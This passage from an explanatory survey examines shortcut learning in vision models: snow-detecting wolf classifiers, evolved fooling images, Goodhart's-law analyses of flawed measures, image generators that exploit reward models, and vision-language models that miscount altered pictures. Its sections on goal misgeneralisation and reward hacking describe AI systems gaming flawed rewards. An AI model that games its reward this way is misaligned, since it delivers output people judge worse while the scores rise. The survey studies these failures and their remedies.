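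This objection defeats the claim that the wolf detector's behaviour reveals an inner goal, but it has less force against a definition that never mentions one. Hadshar also considers the reply that if a capable system behaves as though it had the wrong goal, it is misaligned in practice, whatever is happening inside. But a purely behavioural standard can be too easy to meet. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap has a "behavioural objective", which is to behave like a bottle cap. To avoid this, *Goal Misgeneralization* looks for a non-trivial task on which the model does almost as well as possible. Detecting snow would qualify, but "giving the answers that this network gives" would not.

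Hadshar's other objection is that the ruler example is also a failure of capability, because a network that has learned to associate rulers with malignancy will be bad at predicting malignancy in more varied pictures. Hadshar adds that systems with badly misgeneralised goals are unlikely to be deployed if they also lose their capabilities. That seems too optimistic for classifiers, because one that relies on a shortcut still passes the usual held-out test. The skin classifier that raised more false alarms on pictures with ink was already on the market.

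Many failures under distribution shift look like plain confusion, but in others the system still behaves coherently. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes both kinds in a program that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow a partner that visited them correctly. When the researchers turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the program kept following it and did far worse than a program acting at random.

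The camera-trap networks may have been closer to the first kind. They made about twice as many errors at new locations, but nobody identified another task they were performing well, so calling this a misplaced goal would only restate that they made more errors.

The distinction matters because Langosco and colleagues consider coherent failures more dangerous. A competent program with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach very bad outcomes, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents. This argument applies only weakly to a classifier. A snow detector can be wrong more consistently than an incompetent network, and it will do much worse than chance on reversed backgrounds, but it can only return a wrong label and will not take a series of actions to bring about more snow.

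### How to test for a snow detector

The CoinRun experiments suggest how to find out whether a network detects snow or merely makes mistakes. When there are only two labels, it is hard to tell by counting how often the network labels huskies on snow "wolf". If it does so for 60 out of 100 pictures, it may have followed the snow in 60 and the animal in 40, or it may have followed the snow in 20 and guessed on the other 80.

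More labels help to separate these possibilities. When Park and colleagues tested networks on ten classes of small photographs with misleading textures, some networks gave the texture's label for 82.7% of the pictures and the object's label for 4.7%. The other eight labels together made up 12.6%. Guessing would have spread the answers evenly across all ten labels, so these networks were following the texture. For a similar test with wolves, one could train a network on several animals, each on its own kind of ground, and then count how often its answers match the ground.

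Testing whether a network relies on snow requires both huskies on snow and wolves on grass. A snow detector would get both wrong, while a network that answers "wolf" whenever a picture looks unfamiliar would get the huskies wrong but the wolves right.

The test also has to separate snow from other features that appear with it, as the passable wall separated "right" from "wall". The classifier in the husky experiment responded to snow or a light patch at the bottom of the picture, so it may have detected brightness. The table shows the answers expected from four kinds of network.

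| Test picture | Recognises the animal | Detects snow | Detects a light patch | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on grass | wolf | husky | husky | no pattern |
| Husky on bright snow | husky | wolf | wolf | no pattern |
| Husky on white sand | husky | husky | wolf | no pattern |
| Husky on snow in deep shade | husky | wolf | husky | no pattern |
| Bright snow, animal removed | no clear answer | wolf | wolf | no pattern |

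Removing the animal corresponds to making the coin invisible. If the answers hardly change, the network was making little use of the animal. Edited pictures need controls, because cutting and pasting can disturb a network for reasons unrelated to snow. One control is to replace one patch of snow with another, which leaves the same rough edges without changing the cue. The tests should also include snow unlike that in the training pictures, since a network that recognises only the snowfields it was trained on is not a good snow detector.

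A network that passed all these tests would behave as a snow detector. To count as a case of goal misgeneralisation, it would also have to be able to recognise wolves, which researchers could check by fitting a new last layer on a small set of pictures with every combination of animal and ground. Unlike with Waterbirds, a new last layer made ImageNet networks that relied on texture only slightly more likely to follow shape, so these networks seem to have lacked part of the ability to use shape. But training the whole network on repainted pictures worked far better, and *Goal Misgeneralization* gives no exact limit on how much tuning still counts as quick.

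## What happens when a vision model's score is maximised

Goodhart's law fits a wolf detector more closely when a second program searches for the picture with the highest "wolf" score. The search changes the picture but not the detector's weights. Among ordinary photographs, those with higher scores are more likely to show a wolf, but this correlation breaks down once the program alters pictures to raise the score.

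### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, and on LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits. Their evolutionary algorithm made random changes to copies of existing images and kept any copy that scored higher than all earlier images for some class. One version changed individual pixels, starting from noise. The other evolved a formula that computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repeated shapes.

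"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" evolved images to maximise a classifier's confidence, in the hope of producing recognisable pictures. Within 50 generations, LeNet was classifying meaningless patterns as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of changing individual pixels, its median confidence over all classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had reached 99%. Evolving formulas that generate images raised the median to 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs.

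The "starfish" image contained the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. Blue water is a cue, since a starfish on a table has none. The stitching is a core feature of a baseball, but the image scored highly without showing a recognisable ball. Many images also repeated one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. A search can therefore exploit a classifier even with features of the intended concept, by combining them in ways that no real object does.

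Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. Those boundaries divide the space of all possible images, most of which look nothing like photographs. An image can lie deep inside the "starfish" region, where confidence is high, and still be far from every starfish picture in the training data. A model that also estimated how likely an image was to occur could lower its confidence in such images, but the generative models of 2014 could not do this for ImageNet.

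One defence tested against fooling images was to average the scores of three networks with different architectures, but 231 of the 1,000 classes still had fooling images at 90% confidence or more. Another was to retrain each network with the fooling images as an extra class. This did not help LeNet, even after 15 rounds, but it cut AlexNet's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred from the same kind of formula, into the extra class. It had learned another shortcut, detecting the formula's style, so the improvement might not hold against a search that makes images in a different way.

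### Dumbbells with arms attached

A similar search can help people see what a network has learned. In *Inceptionism*, a Google post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with random noise and gradually changed it towards what a network classifies as, say, a banana. This worked badly until they required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. Their images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggest that the network's training images may never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

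The pictures are good evidence that the network associated arms with the label. They don't show that it would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor or mistake a bare arm for one. Testing that would require edited photographs, like those used to test the copyright tag on the horses. The results of such a search also depend on its constraints. When Nguyen and colleagues followed the gradient of the score without requiring natural-looking images, they got mostly unrecognisable pictures at 99.99% confidence. Adding a constraint made the pictures easier to recognise and slightly lowered the confidence.

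### A measure, a goal and an error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse the effect of maximising a flawed measure with the equation

M = G + ξ

where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the error. For a program that scores pictures, M could be the score and G the quality that people would see in the picture.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure is the goal plus an error. When the goal and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance, the expected goal is half the measure, so choosing a higher score still raises the expected goal.

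Rare, large errors change this. For example, 10,000 pictures might have qualities spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each picture's score equals its quality, except that a glitch unrelated to quality adds 20 points to ten of them.

| Pictures selected by score | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 5.0 |
| Top 1,000 | 9.5 |
| Top 100 | 9.5 |
| Top 20 | 7.5 |
| Top 10 | 5.0 |

Across all the pictures, score and quality correlate at about 0.98. Moderate selection by score works very well, but the strictest selection yields only the glitches and does no better than choosing at random.

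El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general results that depend on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. This happens much more slowly in a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, than in a normal distribution.

| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection on the measure increases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
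| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much thicker tail | Eventually falls |

They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless, and strong when it does harm. The harm in the third row arises because, under a power law, errors above a threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold. For example, suppose the density is proportional to the error to the power −3.5, and only pictures scoring above 3 are selected. A picture of quality 0 needs an error of at least 3 to be selected, and its expected score is then 5. A picture of quality 1 needs an error of only 2, and its expected score is about 4.3. Among the selected pictures, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

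If the score's error is independent of the goal, maximising the score can at worst undo everything that selection had gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if large errors are more common among bad cases, the expected goal can fall without limit, even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study this dependence. If G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among cases with a measure above a high threshold m is approximately

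E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With equal variances and no covariance, this is again half the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the result positive, and conclude that dependence leaves the effect benign. Without that assumption, the result can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the expected goal falls by a quarter of a point for each point added to the threshold. Light tails therefore do not rule out harm when the errors vary a lot and tend to favour bad cases.

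In one heavy-tailed example, large errors are linked to low values of the goal, and maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, contrary to the usual advice that lighter tails are safer. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the error and the goal are linked.

Image models violate the simpler assumptions. Garish colours can raise a picture's score and make the picture worse, so error and goal aren't independent. The theorems also assume selection from a fixed population, whereas an optimiser can make pictures that were rare in it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes optimising against a learned reward as a distribution shift. Errors that average zero on ordinary photographs may not average zero on the new pictures. The theory explains why a high correlation is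 not enough, but it can't predict when a particular image model will start to get worse.

Optimising a flawed reward doesn't always make the true reward fall. Karwowski and colleagues optimised flawed rewards in many small artificial decision problems, and the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the problems, so it isn't an estimate for image models.

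### How image generators come to exploit a reward

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Many developers now train such models further with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring pictures more likely. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking as what occurs when the scores rise but people judge the pictures to be worse.

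A common type of reward model learns from votes between pairs of pictures. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer picture A to picture B is

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. A lead of 2 points means a probability of about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the votes, so anything that predicts votes can become a cue, just as snow did in the husky classifier.

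Some of these cues come from the people whose votes were used to train the reward models. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) finds that four widely used preference models give higher scores to more attractive faces, even with a caption as neutral as "a photo of a face". Many such models started as CLIP, which does not show the pattern, so the bias probably came from the preference data. Reward models can also have opposite biases. According to *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), HPSv2 favours bright, vivid and detailed pictures, while PickScore favours dim, simple and muted ones.

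A generator trained to maximise a reward model's score produces more of whatever that model scores highly. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard reward models overvalue bright light, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator late in training added people the prompt had not mentioned and drifted towards an animated style. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that optimising pictures for either of two common reward models made subjects of diverse appearance look increasingly White.

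### Four rewards and a shared weakness

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) compares how different rewards affect one generator, Janus-Pro. The rewards are HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present; ORM, a language model with vision that judges whether the picture matches the prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO.

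Maximising HPS led to striking backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but less accurate objects. Other measurements began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Maximising Grounding DINO or ORM scores led to simple scenes centred on the object, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier improvements, but the colours stayed unnatural.

Maximising each of the four rewards also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one faulty in each pair, and checked which received the higher score. A tie counts as half correct in the accuracy.

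| Scoring model | Sound picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did little better than chance. The detector and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score, which is understandable because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. ImageReward, which Hong and colleagues did not use for training, did noticeably better than chance, although they call the failure universal.

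ArtifactReward is their remedy. They asked an existing vision-language model whether a picture contained unrealistic artefacts, and automatically improved the question's wording using about 200 labelled pictures. The reward is the model's probability of answering "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They added it to each of the other rewards and trained again. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require general knowledge, for the small and large versions of Janus-Pro.

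| Reward in training | Realism, small | Aesthetics, small | Realism, large | Aesthetics, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.507 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
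| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.560 | 0.510 | 0.636 | 0.584 |

The large model trained on HPS is the clearest example of Goodhart's law here. Training made its pictures more attractive but less realistic, and slightly worse at matching their prompts. Every reward improved both ratings for the small model, so a flawed reward was still useful there despite the visible faults.

ArtifactReward improved realism in every case. It lowered the aesthetic ratings of the models trained on HPS by about 0.07, probably because the pictures lost some of their exaggerated colour. But the ratings come from another learned model, which could share some of ArtifactReward's errors. ArtifactReward scored the faulty picture higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and stronger optimisation could exploit such errors.

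### A changed world and an optimiser

A classifier that relies on snow to recognise wolves fails on a husky in snow, and its error rate depends on how often it is shown such pictures. Maximising a model's score can select for pictures that the model wrongly scores highly. If a reward model is badly wrong about one picture in a million, hardly anyone will notice in ordinary use, but a generator trained on its scores may learn to produce that kind of picture every time. Xiao and colleagues did a small version of this when they searched for the worst background for each object, and the backgrounds they found misled the network on far more objects than random backgrounds did.

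Varying the training pictures can help in both situations. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about five million pairs of votes. Its training randomly changes the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation, much as builders of classifiers vary their photographs. This should make slight changes in colour less useful as a cue, but it doesn't cover every picture an optimiser could produce.

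Examples in which the cue and the concept conflict help both classifiers and reward models. Pictures of waterbirds on land serve this purpose for a classifier, as the sound and faulty pictures behind ArtifactReward do for a reward model. One balanced set of bird pictures can correct a classifier, but an optimiser adapts to each correction, so a developer may have to keep collecting new failures as the generator changes. LeNet's 15 rounds of unsuccessful retraining are an extreme case.

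Combining several models works only if their errors differ. *Follow-Your-Preference* got more balanced pictures by combining reward models with opposite biases. Adding a detector to HPS did not remove the bent rackets, because neither penalised them reliably. Three image classifiers together still accepted many fooling images. Developers can also split the reward into parts. *AutoRubric-T2I* scores pictures against explicit rules, and *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* adds separate scores for requested content, unwanted additions and known forms of reward hacking. Splitting the reward this way requires somebody to identify the problem first, as do methods that need labels for the background.

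A common way to limit optimisation is to penalise KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's outputs have moved from those of the original model. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* found that such penalties delay reward hacking. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can then gain an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring only to the extent that their independence assumptions hold. Limits on optimisation don't help when a hospital's finished classifier receives X-rays from a new scanner, because the classifier is no longer being optimised.

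Researchers disagree about how far to trust another limit, stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in the decision problems they study. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* objects that stopping early leaves the causes of reward hacking in place. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. This argument is compatible with the proof because people's taste in pictures can't be described completely, as a small decision problem can. For an image generator, the practical approach is to have people compare its pictures at intervals during training and stop when they begin to prefer the earlier ones.

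Nguyen and colleagues hoped generative models would provide a defence by rejecting unfamiliar images. This defence has the opposite limitation to a penalty on optimisation. It could catch a picture of static with a high "starfish" score, but it would let through a photograph of a husky on snow because that image is ordinary.

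## Vision-language models that answer from recognition instead of looking

Earlier classifiers learned many of their cues from narrow datasets, such as 20 photographs of wolves and huskies or X-rays from two hospital systems. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned web images might weaken such cues, because a dataset that large probably includes captioned examples of unusual scenes, such as a cow on a beach.

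OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from such pictures, raised this hope in 2021. It classifies a picture by choosing the description that fits best, such as "a photo of a cow". It matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without training on ImageNet's labelled pictures, and it lost much less accuracy on sketches and other unusual pictures of the same objects.

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), Wang, Lin and colleagues objected that researchers had built these harder tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks, and that CLIP, which had learned from different pictures, could have different ones. They sorted photographs of each animal by background and looked for pairs of backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed greatly, such as snow and grass for polar bears. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, also misled CLIP models with other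 architectures and training data, but it had little effect on ImageNet networks. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem.

CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP depends on backgrounds, just as it depends on the carton watermark. It is weaker evidence that CLIP depends on backgrounds more than ImageNet networks do. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them. This gave ImageNet networks the same kind of advantage that CLIP had in the older tests.

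### Cues behind GPT-4o's mistakes

Vision-language models are language models that also take pictures as input and answer questions about them in text. They have no fixed list of labels, and nobody can annotate every possible cue in their training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes and worked back to the cues.

| Step | Questions left |
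|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks | 55,911 |
| GPT-4o gave a wrong answer | 11,225 |
| GPT-4o, shown the error, blamed a misleading cue | 1,717 |
| Two of the researchers agreed | 194 |
| Newly generated pictures confirmed the effect | 124 |

In the last step, GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions with the same correct answer, but included the suspected cue in only one. For a question about the weather, both scenes might be sunny, but one would include a person holding an umbrella. An image generator made ten pictures from each description. Yang and colleagues kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points.

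In one of the 124 cases, ski poles led a model to describe a walking person as skiing. In another, a nearby lake led it to describe a dry person as wet. A few cases less clearly involve a cue. For example, a model that mistakes a mannequin for a real person may have failed to tell two similar things apart.

The researchers tested 15 models on the original pictures, on the new pictures with the cue, and on a random sample of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows results for five of the models.

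| Model | Original pictures | New pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original pictures, largely because of how Yang and colleagues selected the questions. GPT-4o had already answered every one of them incorrectly, so its 15.3% score reflects only changes in its answers between runs. Other models probably share many of its mistakes. A question with an ambiguous picture or a wrong official answer could also have passed the first filter. The 124 questions make up about 0.2% of the original collection, and GPT-4o had answered about 80% of that collection correctly.

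The new pictures are better evidence because nobody chose them individually for having fooled a model. GPT-4o's accuracy was 32 points higher on them than on the originals, the largest rise of any model. Yang and colleagues attribute the general rise to simpler scenes. We would expect GPT-4o's larger rise if selection had lowered its score on the originals.

The researchers also selected among the paired pictures, keeping only questions with a large gap in accuracy. Suppose a cue has no effect, and a model is right on 80% of the pictures with or without it. With ten pictures of each kind, chance would produce a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 8% of the time. If the three models' results were independent, about 22% of such questions would pass, or about 42 of the 194. Since 124 passed, chance is unlikely to explain most of them, though it probably exaggerated some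 of the gaps.

The models scored about 30 to 50 points higher on ordinary questions than on new pictures with the cue, but ordinary questions may also be easier in other ways, so those scores don't show how the models would have done without the cue. The firmest result is that for each of the 124 questions, at least one model did much worse when the picture contained the cue, but the questions were selected to meet that condition.

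### What fine-tuning gained and cost

Yang and colleagues then trained two open models further on some of the 124 correlations and tested them on the others. For example, a model trained on pictures with misleading umbrellas might be tested on pictures with misleading ski poles.

| Further training | Llama, original pictures | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, original pictures | Qwen, ordinary questions |
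|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| New pictures with the cue | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| New pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on the new pictures roughly doubled accuracy on cues that the models had not seen in training, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general skill of looking past the dominant cue, and that they had needed shortcuts for part of their accuracy on ordinary questions.

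Another possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid whichever answer the scene suggested most strongly, since the cue pointed to a wrong answer in every new training picture. That rule would carry over to unfamiliar cues but do badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Adding ordinary questions to the training recovered about half of the loss, which fits either explanation. A better test would train the model on equal numbers of pictures with helpful and misleading cues.

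*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method meant to remove links between objects and backgrounds while keeping the model's ability to recognise the objects. It aims to reduce hallucination, in which a model reports an object that isn't in the picture, often because the object usually appears in such scenes. The method divides pictures into a set to retain and a set to forget. Training keeps the model's answers on the first set and lowers the probability of its cue-driven answers on the second. The paper reports fewer hallucinations in most of its tests. The models tested include Qwen3.5-9B (2026).

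One version of the method retains pictures that show the object without its usual surroundings and forgets those that show the surroundings without the object. Since the object is absent from every training picture that shows the surroundings, a model could reverse the old shortcut and treat the surroundings as evidence that the object is absent. The paper reserves the pictures that show both or neither for evaluation, which would expose such a reversal.

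### Five-legged animals and four-striped logos

Counting questions make a cleaner test because an editor can change the correct answer while leaving almost everything else in the picture the same. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard, then asked models to count the legs, stripes and rows. The questions never mentioned the usual number.

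Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question correctly in an initial check that they knew the unaltered subjects. On the altered pictures, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and about 76% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version.

| Task | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Legs of animals with one leg too many | 2.1% |
| Parts of altered logos | 6.1% |
| Stars or stripes on altered flags | 9.3% |
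| Pieces on an altered chess or xiangqi board | 26.3% |
| Rows or columns of altered game boards | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |

The illusions raise the mean, which is about 11% without them. Their questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would score 50%, and half of the pictures were unaltered.

A model could fail some of the tasks without relying on recognition, because the badge on a car is small and a 19-by-19 Go board has many lines to count. The animal images are more convincing evidence that models answer from recognition, because five legs are easy to count and each leg takes up a large part of the picture. About 94% of the wrong answers about animals gave the usual number of legs.

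The models' vision encoders apparently captured the extra legs. Vo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on encoder features, and it identified the number of legs with 95% accuracy. Last-layer retraining had given a similar result for networks trained on Waterbirds.

Removing the background raised mean accuracy from 17% to 38%. The share of familiar answers fell by about 41 points, almost twice the gain in accuracy, so the models probably replaced many of those answers with different wrong ones. For a logo, the "background" was the shoe or car around it, which a model can use to predict the brand. Removing it also makes the logo easier to find, so the gain can't all be due to a weaker cue.

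### CounterCount

The low score in *Vision Language Models are Biased* reflects both reliance on familiar answers and the difficulty of counting. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by using mostly small counts and pairing each altered picture with an unaltered one. They had an image generator make a realistic picture of a familiar subject, such as a car with four wheels, and then edit it to show six wheels. People checked every picture and had the generator redo the poor ones. The final dataset has 554 pairs covering 379 subjects, from giraffes to national flags.

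Each question had four answer choices: the usual count, the altered count and two other numbers. The researchers tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and two commercial models from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. For the main comparison, they switched off reasoning, the intermediate text that many models can write before they answer.

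| | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Mean of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

On the altered pictures, the models chose the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. The usual count made up 77% of the errors, compared with about a third if the errors had been random. When the models had to write a number instead of choosing one, their mean accuracy was slightly lower, at 46.8%.

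Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on unaltered pictures, but on altered ones it scored well below two open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open model there. On an unaltered picture, recalling the usual number gives the same answer as counting, so choosing among these models by their accuracy on unaltered pictures would be the same mistake as choosing a classifier that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on.

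The human score is a little inflated because it is a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which removes most individual mistakes. All participants had also passed a short qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew that unusual counts could appear. But this knowledge explains little of the gap, because when Alzahrani and colleagues warned both people and models that some pictures were altered, people scored 97.8% and the models averaged only 53.8%.

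Some of the errors still come from difficulty in counting. Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 20% for bugs to 82% for houses. The models gave the usual number for 73% of the altered bugs but only 9% of the altered houses, where a change such as three chimneys on a cottage is unusual but possible.

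The models gave the usual count for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part missing, but for only 22–36% of those with a part added. In ordinary photographs, an animal that seems to have three legs nearly always has a fourth hidden behind the others, so assuming a fourth leg would usually be right, but there is no similar everyday reason to discount an extra leg.

### Blurring, warning and reasoning

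Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways to make the models use what was in the picture. They blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. They warned the models that some pictures were altered and told them to count only what they saw. They switched on reasoning in four open models. Finally, they changed the models' attention weights, which set how much each part of the input contributes at each step, to give the counted parts more influence.

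| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered pictures | Usual count given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the rest of the picture | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Warning | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Reasoning | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Stronger attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

All four helped, but none closed a tenth of the gap between models and people. The figure for attention is an upper limit, because the researchers tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best, and the method needs a person to mark the relevant parts first.

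The small effect of reasoning matters because people often use current models with reasoning on. CounterCount measured this effect on two sizes of Qwen3.5 and two of Gemma-4, with only one run each. It did not test Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning, so its main results can't show how those two would do with it on.

Vo and colleagues had already tested commercial reasoning models. On chess pieces, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini scored between 27% and 44%, while two models without reasoning scored about 9%. Reasoning made no such difference on animal legs. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. Vo and colleagues attribute the fall to "overthinking", but models may also write more when a question is hard, which would produce the same pattern. When o4-mini had tools to crop and enlarge a picture, its accuracy rose with the time it spent using them, but it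 used them for only about 30% of the questions.

Results on model size conflict. Vo and colleagues found that larger versions of two open models gave the familiar answer more often. In CounterCount, larger versions generally did better, except for Gemma-3. The models differ in age as well as size, and newer training may have changed the pattern.

*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models, including leading commercial ones, and none exceeded 60% on counting objects in pictures. Students had collected the questions around October 2025 because the best chatbots of the time failed them, and the researchers later removed those that models solved easily. As with SpuriVerse's original pictures, the scores therefore don't estimate accuracy on ordinary counting. The counting result also rests on few questions, since only about 43 of the 235 combine a picture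 with a text answer. Still, it suggests that newer models, nine months later, had not overcome all the known failures.

### Whether a remembered fact is a cue

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs is making an error similar to that of the wolf classifier, which responded to snow. If the question is how many legs the picture shows, the intended concept is the number of visible legs. The dog's head, fur and general outline are a cue, because they predict that number without being part of it. The remembered fact that dogs have four legs is the learned link between the cue and the answer. The wolf classifier also stored such a link in its weights, between snow and the label "wolf".

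Two of CounterCount's results support this reading. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the models did not need the name to give the usual count. Blurring the parrot's body made the usual answer slightly less common, as expected if recognising the bird triggered it. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name into the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, so words can strengthen the link between recognising a subject and giving the usual answer.

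The researchers also used patterned grids that involve no remembered facts. They invented patterns in which the number of marks in a cell depended on its position, then changed one cell. In about 43% of the answers, the models gave the number that the surrounding cells implied, relying on a regularity that existed only in that picture.

A dog's usual number of legs is a cue much like the snow behind a wolf, but more reliable. Wolves often stand on grass, whereas very few dogs have five legs, so the training data contain hardly any examples that conflict with the cue. Relying on it can even be sensible. If one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs and a model misreads the number of legs 1% of the time, a dog that the model reads as five-legged has only about a 1% chance of having five legs, so "four" is the better answer.

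The warning changes this calculation. If a tenth of the pictures are altered, the same evidence makes five legs about 92% likely. A model that weighed the evidence properly would change most of its answers, but the 16 models improved by only 4.3 points. Their vision may be less accurate than in this example, but the linear classifier's success at counting legs suggests that poor vision isn't the whole explanation. A model should rely less on background knowledge when told it may not apply, but these models mostly kept relying on it.

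### Robots that follow the camera angle

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build these models by fine-tuning a vision-language model on recorded demonstrations. If the demonstrations of two tasks never share a camera angle, the angle identifies the task as well as the instruction does.

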